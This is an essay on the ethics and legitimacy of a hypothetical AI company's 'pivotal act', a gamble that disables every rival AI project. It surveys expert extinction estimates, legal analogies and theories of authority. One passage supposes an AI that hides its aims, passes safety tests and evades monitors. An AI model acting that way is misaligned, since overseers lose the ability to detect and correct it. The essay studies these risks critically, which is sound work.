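### Three people look at the same plan

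Suppose the company describes its plan to two outsiders, a diplomat and an engineer, who both put the default risk at 10% for different reasons. The diplomat expects governments to stop the race in time, but he accepts the company's view of how dangerous its own system is. The engineer thinks alignment is much easier than the company fears, so she also thinks the company's system is fairly safe.

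| | Default risk | Gamble risk | Effect of the plan on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 90% | 50% | down 40 points |
| The diplomat | 10% | 50% | up 40 points |
| The engineer | 10% | 5% | down 5 points |

The diplomat and the engineer agree about the default risk but reach opposite verdicts. A lower default risk turns the plan into a disaster only if the gamble risk does not fall with it. The company estimates the gamble risk at five-ninths of the default risk. If that ratio holds, the gamble reduces the risk of extinction whatever the default risk is. At a default risk of 10%, the gamble risk would be about 5.6%, close to the engineer's figure.

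A critic who says only that the company is too pessimistic has not refuted the plan. The critic also has to explain why the default risk is low. If other people are likely to stop the race, the company should leave its system switched off. If AI is less dangerous than the company thinks, the company's own AI is less dangerous too, and the plan may still be justified.

The engineer might still prefer to wait. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone unless somebody intervenes, and a 90% chance that it will kill nobody. She could find out which is true with a year of research, but if the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that disaster strikes during that year. Suppose also that the gamble carries a 5% risk of killing everyone in either case, because a system that attacks every rival project at once could be deadly even if ordinary AI development is safe. If she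 waits, there is a 1% chance that disaster strikes during the year. There is also a 9% chance that the danger is real but the year passes safely, and gambling then adds 5% of that 9%, or 0.45%. The total risk is about 1.5%, compared with 5% if she gambles now.

By the company's figures, waiting for the same year of research and then gambling only if necessary would lower the risk from 50% to just 49.5%, because the company is already nearly sure what the research would find.

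The engineer's result depends on where her 5% comes from. If the gamble is dangerous only when AI itself is, with a 50% risk in that case and none otherwise, waiting raises the total risk slightly to 5.5%. But she would then believe there is a 90% chance that the company is about to wreck every rival's work for no reason, and she could reasonably want to find out whether AI is dangerous first.

### What other people think the risk is

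In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them again how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. The 2023 median on the same question was 5%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

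AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people to take its survey, and only about a tenth replied. The organisers think the respondents probably include too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

Several other groups have produced figures by asking different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated 24 dangers over three rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and Kommersant's Russian news report *Politico* describe polls of ordinary Americans.

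| Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Each of 24 dangers causes a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 |
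| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe loss of power, if AI development goes on unimpeded | Mean 50.5% |
| 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it was |
| 2,100 US adults, September 2026 | Whether there is a real risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% said there was, and 17% called it almost certain |

None of these answers is exactly an estimate of default risk. The panel's 10% is for a disaster that up to nine-tenths of humanity would survive, so its figure for sudden extinction should be lower. A loss of $100 billion is an even lower threshold. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap between their 50% and the researchers' median.

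Estimates from people inside the industry are just as hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% with no end date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His figure therefore excludes the possibility of treaties and pauses, which an estimate of default risk has to include. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% up to 99.9%, including 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive.

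These surveys suggest that the company's 90% estimate is an outlier, though not unique. If they accepted the company's estimate of its plan's risk, most of the experts would find the plan far more dangerous than doing nothing. Public opinion does not help the company much either. In the September poll, 48% wanted a pause in developing advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. But a pause is not a pivotal act, and people who want a pause have not said they would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

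Past forecasts give the pessimists some support, but only on the speed of progress. In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By late 2024 the date for even odds had moved to 2042, although the date for automating every occupation was still 2098, and nobody is sure why the two answers are 56 years apart. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025.

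Underestimating how fast AI improves is different from underestimating how likely it is to kill people. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, which should make us suspicious of new ones but doesn't show that they are false, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### How somebody arrives at a number

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways we might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become that powerful, we might survive because its goals are harmless (alignment) or because we can reliably detect and disable any system with harmful goals (oversight). Each survival story gets a probability on the assumption that the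 earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four probabilities of failure.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
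| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Small disagreements grow quickly when people multiply them. The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each story, but thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely. Cappelen and colleagues also consider somebody who gives each story between 5% and 25%, which puts the total anywhere from 32% to 81%. (They give 24% for the lower end, which looks like a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

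"AI Survival Stories" argues that the risk is at least 5%. Even if you are 80% sure that scientific barriers or a ban on AI research will keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, you need to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would save us otherwise to get the risk down to 5%. But the paper looks thousands of years ahead and counts near-extinction and a serious loss of human autonomy, so its figure would be lower for extinction alone.

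A critic who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book online used the same method to estimate the risk at 2.6%. The critic gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment if ordinary training fails to do so. The critic then gives a 60% chance that near-misses frighten people into shutting AI down, and a 20% chance that a hostile AI could not defeat humanity. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. The critic still considers this an insanely high risk. Lowering the two 70% figures to 30% raises the result to 14%.

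To reach the company's 90% with those five steps, each step would have to be about 98% likely to fail. That sounds overconfident, but a serious argument for it is that one failure might make the rest almost certain. An AI able to hide its aims could pass its safety tests, avoid near-misses and evade its monitors. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks near-certainty is premature because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or how society will change before such an AI exists, but adds that this uncertainty should not reassure sceptics.

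The estimate also depends on which steps are chosen. Listing several ways to survive gives a low risk, because every one of them has to fail, while listing several independent ways to die gives a high one. Four dangers of 20% each, for example, give a total risk of 59%. In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that their four survival stories may not end the danger. She says AI could gradually weaken financial, political and military systems until some shock brings them down together, and a technical plateau would not prevent that.

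Vredenburgh points out that a cautious regulator might approve each new model but forbid the whole series, so people can disagree about how much to count as one choice. The company makes such a decision in its estimate when it treats its deployment as a single choice set against a race it has already spent years running.

The survival stories also explain why the diplomat and the engineer disagree. The diplomat trusts a ban and the engineer trusts alignment, but only alignment will make the company's system safer. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom *given that strategy* rather than one overall figure. To complete its argument, a company that announces a high p(doom) must also estimate the probability of doom given its own strategy.

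### When people agree for incompatible reasons

The company and the engineer both favour the plan, but their agreement is not reassuring. They agree only because each thinks one of the other's risk estimates is wrong. The engineer puts the default risk at 10%, and the company puts the gamble risk at 50%. If both of those estimates are right, as the diplomat believes, the plan would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

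The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The usual example is a duel in which both men want to fight because each is 85% sure he will win, so at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Economists normally count a change as an improvement if everyone prefers it, but Mongin argued that this rule is not compelling when people's preferences agree only because differences in their beliefs and values happen to cancel out.

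Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a precise test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). Everyone involved must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of beliefs that, if shared, would lead them all to prefer it. The duel fails this test because no single estimate makes both men likely winners. A pivotal act could fail in the same way. Suppose two governments back the company's plan, each is 80% sure that it will end up controlling the system, and neither would agree if it put its own chance below 60%. No shared estimate can give both of them as much as a 60% chance, so the plan is a bet between them with everyone's lives at stake.

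The company and the engineer pass this test easily, since both want humanity to survive and both would favour the plan on the company's figures. Mongin's objection is broader and still applies to them. A majority vote for the gamble would be much better evidence in its favour if the supporters' reasons could all be true together.

Agreement can also be less independent than it looks. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their figure of 10% matches the researchers' latest median. But language models are trained on what people write, so their agreement adds little to what people had already said.

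### Reasons that other people could accept

John Rawls thought a state may use its power over citizens only on terms that all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he says arguments about the most basic political questions should rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". He applies this limit even to beliefs that may be true, because sensible people often read difficult evidence differently, and being sure does not entitle one of them to force her reading on the rest.

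An estimate of 90% for the default risk is very controversial, so Rawls's standard seems to rule out the company's plan. But an estimate of 1% is controversial too, and a government has to assume something about AI even if it decides to leave AI alone.

Jonathan Quong offers a way around this in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He distinguishes disagreements between people who share some basic premises from disagreements between people who share none. Two citizens who both want fewer road deaths may disagree about whether a lower speed limit would help, but each can see why the other's argument is relevant, and the government may act on either view. A citizen who wants the limit because of a revelation in a dream gives people who do not trust his dreams no reason to agree. Disagreements about extinction are mostly of the first kind, since nearly everybody wants humanity to survive.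 On this view the company would have to show people evidence they could examine and answer, which a private estimate does not provide, but it would not have to convince everyone that the figure is 90%. Quong is also writing about governments that answer to their citizens, whereas the company answers to its shareholders.

Critics think public justification is the wrong requirement. David Enoch argues in *Against Public Reason* (2015) that someone who acts on a belief relies on its truth, not on the fact that she holds it. The company would say it is acting because everyone is about to die, which would be an excellent reason if true. Steven Wall has asked whether the demand for public justification defeats itself, since reasonable people disagree about that demand too.

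Enoch is right that people can act only on what they believe. But the company also believes, or should, that thousands of informed people have considered the same question and that half of them put the risk at 10% or less. Their views are evidence about how reliable its judgment is, so given its own beliefs, the company should be less sure of its 90% estimate than if nobody had disagreed.

### What the law asks of a frightened person

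A woman who kills a man in self-defence may go free even if he turns out to have been harmless. The legal textbook chapter *§ 18.05 Self-Defense* describes a standard under which she must have believed that deadly force was necessary, and a reasonable person in her place must have believed it too. The law therefore accepts an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable.

The company's staff would meet the first condition but would have trouble with the second, because a reasonable person who learned how widely experts disagree would at least hesitate. She need not agree with the majority, which can be wrong, but she must have considered its view.

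Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, a defendant's actual belief can support a defence, but if he was reckless or negligent in forming it, he loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. A man who recklessly mistakes a visitor for a murderer and kills him may escape a murder conviction but still be guilty of manslaughter.

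The code has a similar rule for choosing the lesser of two evils. The defendant's belief that his act was necessary counts, but his opinion does not settle whether the harm he avoided was the greater one. He loses the defence to charges of recklessness if he was reckless in judging the necessity or in bringing about the situation. Both limits could apply to the company. The code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that knows most experts put the danger far below 90%, and goes ahead without letting anyone check its figure, is disregarding a substantial risk that it is wrong. The limit on bringing about the situation could apply because the company helped to create the race.

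Under another of the code's rules, someone who is justified in shooting an attacker but recklessly endangers bystanders cannot use that justification as a defence to a charge of recklessness towards them. The farmer in Malawi is a bystander to the gamble on AI.

Evidence also affects what the company may do to its rivals. Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, argues that a person becomes liable to defensive harm only if she is doing wrong relative to her own evidence. On this view, a rival whose evidence suggests that its models are safe would not be liable, even if those models were going to kill everyone. If the company has secret test results showing that the models are unsafe, it could change this by sending them to the rival. A rival that read them and carried on would be much easier to blame.

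### Who gains if the estimate is right

The company has a large stake in both of its estimates. A high default risk and a low gamble risk would together permit it to disable every competitor in the world, so an error in either estimate that favours the plan would also favour the company. The estimates may still be right. But a judge who owns shares in a firm must hand its case to a colleague even if she would have decided it fairly, because the losing side could not know that she had.

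SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind urged people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He may well be right, but people who could not justify their jobs to themselves will mostly have left already, so those who remain will tend to think their company makes things safer.

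Critics of AI have interests too. An author with a book about extinction, or a charity that raises money to prevent it, would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. Palisade Research, which published the interviews, says its sample is unrepresentative and includes too many members of safety teams. The sensible response is to get estimates from several people whose income and reputation do not depend on the answer, and to let them see the company's test results.

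### The pessimist who cannot prove it

Refusing the gamble also relies on an estimate. A public that tells the company to wait is betting that the default risk is low or that a better option will appear. If the public is wrong, it may lose everyone's best chance of survival. The people who would die in that case have not consented to the default risk either.

The company's plan raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points if the diplomat is right and lowers it by 40 if the company is right. Someone who wants only to keep that risk low should therefore back the plan if she thinks the company's figures are more than 50% likely to be the correct ones. That standard is lower than proof, but a company that wants eight billion people to trust its figures that much over the diplomat's has to give them some reason to do so.

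A party's estimate might be right and still fail to persuade others. The night before the shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the firm that made its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. They had worrying evidence but no proof. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. If people had to prove a danger before anybody acted on it, many true warnings would be ignored.

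The engineers, however, were asking NASA to wait for warmer weather. If they had been wrong, the launch would have been late. The company is asking to take a gamble that it estimates has a 50% chance of ending in extinction, so its warning needs much more support than the engineers' warning did. It can answer that waiting is the dangerous choice this time, but that answer depends on the estimate in dispute.

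A rule that let people act on their own unproven estimates would apply to everyone who has one. Answers from researchers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%, and with a spread that wide, somebody will always be frightened enough to think a terrible gamble is an improvement. At most one of several incompatible estimates can be correct, and the people who hold the others will feel just as sure. Governments that refuse even to look at the company's evidence deserve part of the blame for what follows, but the farmer in Malawi, who never had the chance to look at it, would face the same 50% risk.

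## Who could have the authority to decide for humanity

Suppose the company is right that the default risk is 90%, that its plan would reduce it to 50%, and that nobody has a safer option. The plan would then have a good claim to be justified, at least for people who think causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. The legitimacy of going ahead would still depend on whether the decision belongs to the company.

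### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer authority from expertise. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but denies that this entitles those people to give orders. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even in medicine, he points out, a doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent.

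*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument that Estlund opposes: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only an elite knows them. Estlund instead denies that knowing the answers gives anyone the right to rule. His objection therefore applies even if the company's risk estimates are correct.

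Suppose one religion is true and its believers know what the law should be. If knowing best were enough to justify ruling, they would have authority over everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt them. Estlund thinks atheists could reject that authority even if the pope knew God's will. On his view, a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections carry no moral weight, such as people who think their race should rule.

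The company would have to exclude its critics as crazy or vicious. Half of the AI researchers in the latest survey put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or less. We are assuming these researchers are wrong, but they are neither crazy nor vicious, and they cannot see that the company is right unless it shows them.

Critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between objections that count and those that don't. Some add that Estlund's requirement would rule out democracy too, since reasonable people can also object to elections. Estlund concedes some of this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He agrees that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, and that some bosses are legitimate, but he argues that being right isn't enough to make a boss legitimate.

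Juries have authority even over people who disagree with their verdicts. After a proper trial, a jailer must not free a convict because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong, and a neighbour must not punish a man whom the jury acquitted. Estlund thinks that, within limits, these duties hold even if the verdict was mistaken. They hold partly because trials, with their evidence, cross-examination and deliberation, are fairly good at finding the truth. Fairness alone would not be enough, since a coin toss is also fair and nobody would accept one as a verdict.

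By this reasoning, a company that acts alone is a vigilante, even if its estimate of the risk is correct. The company can reply that no institution has the authority to decide such cases. That is true and gives it a better excuse, but it should also be trying to get such an institution set up.

In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) discuss, Estlund credits majority rule with a further advantage over rule by experts. People who lose a vote are subject to the majority only in that case, whereas under rule by experts some people are permanently subject to others. Landa and Pevnick doubt that this advantage applies as readily to representative democracy as to direct democracy. An extinction gamble weakens it further, because the people who lose the vote might never get another one to win.

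### When following an expert makes sense

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz is more favourable to experts. In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends his "service conception", on which authority is justified by what it does for the people under it. You have authority over me if I would act better on the reasons I already have by following your directions than by using my own judgement. For example, a ship's captain has reason not to run aground, and he is more likely to avoid it by following the harbour pilot. Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry.

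His account may give the company some authority over rival developers. They also have reason not to kill everyone, so if the company can judge the danger and they cannot, they may have a duty to obey when it tells them to stop training. The gamble is different because the company isn't directing anyone. The farmer in Malawi cannot act better by following the company's orders if it simply switches on a system that has a 45% chance of killing him.

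Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, draw the same distinction between authority, which creates duties, and coercion, which takes away options. For example, a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed slows you down without commanding you to slow down. They think such a restriction coerces people only if they cannot easily go elsewhere, as a shopper can leave a vegan supermarket for another one. A company's deployment of an AI system that endangers humanity meets this condition, because nobody can go anywhere beyond its reach.

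Even orders to the rivals would face two difficulties that *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) finds in any authority based on expertise. First, people must be able to tell who the expert is. Suppose you judge a question correctly 60% of the time, a real expert does so 95% of the time, and another claimant always contradicts the expert. Following one of them helps you only if you can pick out the real expert more than about 61% of the time. Second, political authority requires most people to recognise the same expert, and every large AI company can produce its own.

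Viehoff thinks it is much harder to identify moral experts than technical ones. You can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, even if you can't make shoes yourself. But you can judge someone's moral record only by your own moral views, so people who disagree about morality will choose different experts. A doctor on a plane can tell a passenger how to restart a patient's heart without being an expert on whether to save the patient. Likewise, the company's engineers could tell a government which plan has the lower risk without having the authority to choose it.

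Estlund has an argument that might help the company. A flight attendant, trying to help the injured after a crash, orders an uninjured passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks that because it is wrong to refuse, the refusal has no moral effect, and the passenger comes under her authority anyway. If the farmer knew that the company's figures were correct, and his refusal condemned others to a 90% risk, his position might somewhat resemble the passenger's. But the passenger can see the injured people, and the attendant asks him to carry bandages, while the company asks the farmer to accept a 45% chance of dying.

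### Guardians of dangerous weapons

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl contrasted democracy with guardianship, which is rule by a minority supposedly better qualified than everyone else. He argued that the United States had drifted into guardianship for the most dangerous decisions its government could make. Proper guardians would need technical knowledge, good moral judgement and a real wish to serve the public. Dahl did not think that training in physics or strategy supplied the moral judgement needed to decide, for example, how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own safety.

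The company's decision also mixes technical and moral questions. Whether the gamble is justified depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and training neural networks doesn't teach anyone the answer. Dahl accepted that citizens could delegate decisions to experts as long as the citizens could take the power back, but they could not do that after a failed gamble.

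Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of English, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that weapons which let one person kill millions are incompatible with a social contract, because they leave the population no part in deciding whether to fight. A US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

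Defenders of the president's power reply that a missile can arrive in half an hour, so there is no time for a debate. Scarry had already rejected this view of emergencies in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), using cardiopulmonary resuscitation as one example. A bystander can start it within seconds because others worked out the procedure years earlier and taught it to the public. On this account, people should decide who may order a desperate act long before anybody needs one.

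### Everyone the decision affects

Many democrats accept the **all-affected principle**, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why a town should not vote to dump its sewage in a river that another town drinks from.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who gets to vote. If the first town chooses to build a treatment plant instead, the second town is not affected and should not have voted. Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. He suggests that if this is impractical, we should limit what a group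 may do to outsiders, or make it compensate them.

An extinction gamble affects every living person whichever way the decision goes, so Goodin's circularity does not arise for them. This makes giving the whole world a vote sound less absurd than it would for most decisions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk. They think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if all goes well. That would be advance compensation for a harm that nobody could compensate afterwards, but it would not give her a say in the decision.

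The table shows how far some possible deciders are from giving one to everybody. The population shares are approximate.

| Decider | Who can hold it to account | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its directors and shareholders | Practically everyone |
| The United States | Its voters, courts and Congress | About 96% of humanity |
| NATO | The governments of 32 countries | About 88% of humanity |
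| The UN Security Council | 15 governments, five with a veto | People whose governments have no seat, and many whose governments do |
| The UN General Assembly | Almost every government, with one vote each | People whose governments ignore them |
| A worldwide vote | Every adult | Children and future people |

**A company** can act for people who have hired it, as a bodyguard can, but the public did not hire the company taking this gamble. Its directors must answer to its owners, and a promise in its charter to benefit humanity does not give humanity the power to dismiss them.

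**A single state** has a much stronger claim to decide for its own citizens. A democracy can tax people who voted against the tax and send soldiers into danger, and its citizens would have less reason to complain about the gamble if their parliament had debated it in public. The decision would still not bind the rest of the world. China has more people than all the NATO countries combined, but they cannot vote their government out. A government also has a special duty to protect its own people, which can make it a poor judge of risks to people elsewhere.

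**An alliance** has more people who might notice a mistake, and its members can refuse to take part. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would start with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. They chose a small council because those two countries lead AI development and because fewer parties can change the rules faster. This is a plausible way to stop a race, since a ban can start with the countries that are racing.

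Authority to stop a race would not give the council authority to gamble on building superintelligence. People living under a ban can still argue for its repeal, but they may not survive the gamble. Yet the council could face both decisions. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to compare the risk of somebody secretly building superintelligence with the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Two governments would then face the same problem as the company.

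A world body comes closer to having this authority. The UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. That could plausibly cover destroying a reckless developer's data centre. It is much harder to read a power to keep the peace as permission to risk everyone's life, including the lives of people in peaceful countries.

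The General Assembly includes almost every state but gives each one vote, so Tuvalu, with ten thousand people, counts as much as India, with 1.4 billion. Countries with about 8% of the world's population could supply a two-thirds majority. Many member governments also do not answer to their own people. Still, a public debate in the Assembly would force the company to explain itself to the farmer's government, which no other existing arrangement would do.

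Häggström demands at least **a global majority**. Nobody has held a worldwide vote, and more than half of humanity lives in seven countries, so people elsewhere could be outvoted even if they nearly all agreed. Voters might also know too little. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group of independent voters is almost sure to choose correctly if each is more likely than not to be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 26% of the time if each is right 49% of the time, and in that case adding voters lowers the chance further.

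Steingrüber and Baum also ask who justifies the procedure. Somebody has to decide whether a simple majority is enough, who counts the votes and what happens if a government stops its citizens from voting. People could reasonably object to any answer, and a vote on the voting rules would need its own rules. National democracies tolerate the same problem partly because a later parliament can fix a bad rule.

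### What a vote cannot settle

A majority's authority has limits even when the procedure is good. Estlund's example of a binding but unjust decision is a tax that is somewhat too high, and he stipulates that the taxpayer can still live a decent life. He says there must be limits beyond which a democratic decision does not bind, but he does not try to say where they are. A decision that may kill the people who voted against it is an obvious candidate for one that exceeds them.

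In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a limit on what even an elected parliament can authorize. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had passed a law letting the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane that was about to be used as a weapon. The court struck down this power for planes with innocent people on board. It rejected the argument that the passengers would soon die anyway, and noted that people on the ground could know little for certain about what was happening in the plane.

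A defender of the gamble could say that the passengers would die only to save other people, whereas the gamble gives everyone a better chance. That difference is real and would matter to dissenters who believed the figures. But the court was also worried about treating people as already lost. By the company's figures, each dissenter has a 10% chance of living if nobody acts, and a majority that exposes her to the gamble gives up that chance on her behalf.

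Children need somebody to decide for them. Most would benefit if the company's figures are correct, and a ten-year-old has more years to gain from the gamble than almost any adult. But adults have less freedom to take risks with a child's life than with their own. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1944 that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not make martyrs of their children, and doctors often get court orders to give blood to the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. Under that standard, a guardian would need good evidence that the gamble was the child's best chance, and a parent's vote in a referendum would not provide it.

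The all-affected principle breaks down for future people because they will never exist if the gamble goes badly, so whether they count as affected depends on the decision itself. A few places have appointed someone to speak for them, such as Wales, which has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Such a person could argue that the gamble raises the chance that anyone will live in the year 2200 from 10% to 50%, or that a few more years of diplomacy would raise it further. But unborn people cannot elect anyone to decide which argument is right.

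### Emergency powers

The company might argue that these limits apply only in ordinary times, since governments override people's rights in emergencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Even then, the government may not suspend the right to life.

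Emergency powers also normally come with an end date. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for a specific task, such as winning a war, for at most six months. The purpose was to restore normal government, in which nobody held that much power. An act that may kill everyone could make that return impossible, so a rule that permits extraordinary but temporary measures is a poor basis for authorizing it.

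Irreversibility alone does not make an act illegitimate. Firefighters dynamite houses to stop a fire from spreading, and doing nothing can be irreversible too. But some history should make us suspicious of people who declare an irreversible act necessary. In April 1927, as the Mississippi rose, Louisiana officials blew up a levee below New Orleans to protect the city, after its leading bankers pressed them to. The water flooded the homes of about 10,000 people downstream. Levees upriver soon broke, which would have relieved the pressure on the city anyway. Most of the victims received very little of the compensation they had been promised.

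The danger was real, and nobody could have been sure that the upstream levees would break. But the bankers decided, for people with less influence, that those people's homes could be sacrificed. A government with emergency powers can at least face courts and voters later. The company would have no such powers, and if it failed, there would be nobody for it to answer to.

### The Superintelligence Statement

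The best-known proposal for authorising superintelligence puts the burden on those who want to build it. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

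Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The AI Safety Newsletter put the total at over 50,000. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher who signed, said the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

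The two conditions answer the two halves of Estlund's problem. Public support is needed because scientists can say whether a system is safe but cannot decide for everybody that it is worth building. Scientific consensus is still needed because a system can be unsafe even if the public wants it. Both conditions are imprecise, since the sentence does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which countries' publics count or how anyone would measure their support.

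If the company's plan uses a superintelligence, the prohibition would also forbid it, however popular it became, because scientists could not reach a consensus that a plan with a 45% chance of killing everyone is safe. The signatories were thinking of a deliberate project to build superintelligence in fairly normal conditions, and did not say what should happen if the prohibition fails and a rival is about to finish. A rule for that case would have to compare the dangers of the available options instead of requiring that a project be safe.

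### What polls have asked

Along with the statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the poll, which the firm conducted by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering, people read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

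| Attitude to development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| In between | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% includes 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. When the survey asked "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI", international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth. People who scored badly on a test of what AI can already do put the companies first. About half of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development, so the people best placed to take the company's gamble have quite different views from the public.

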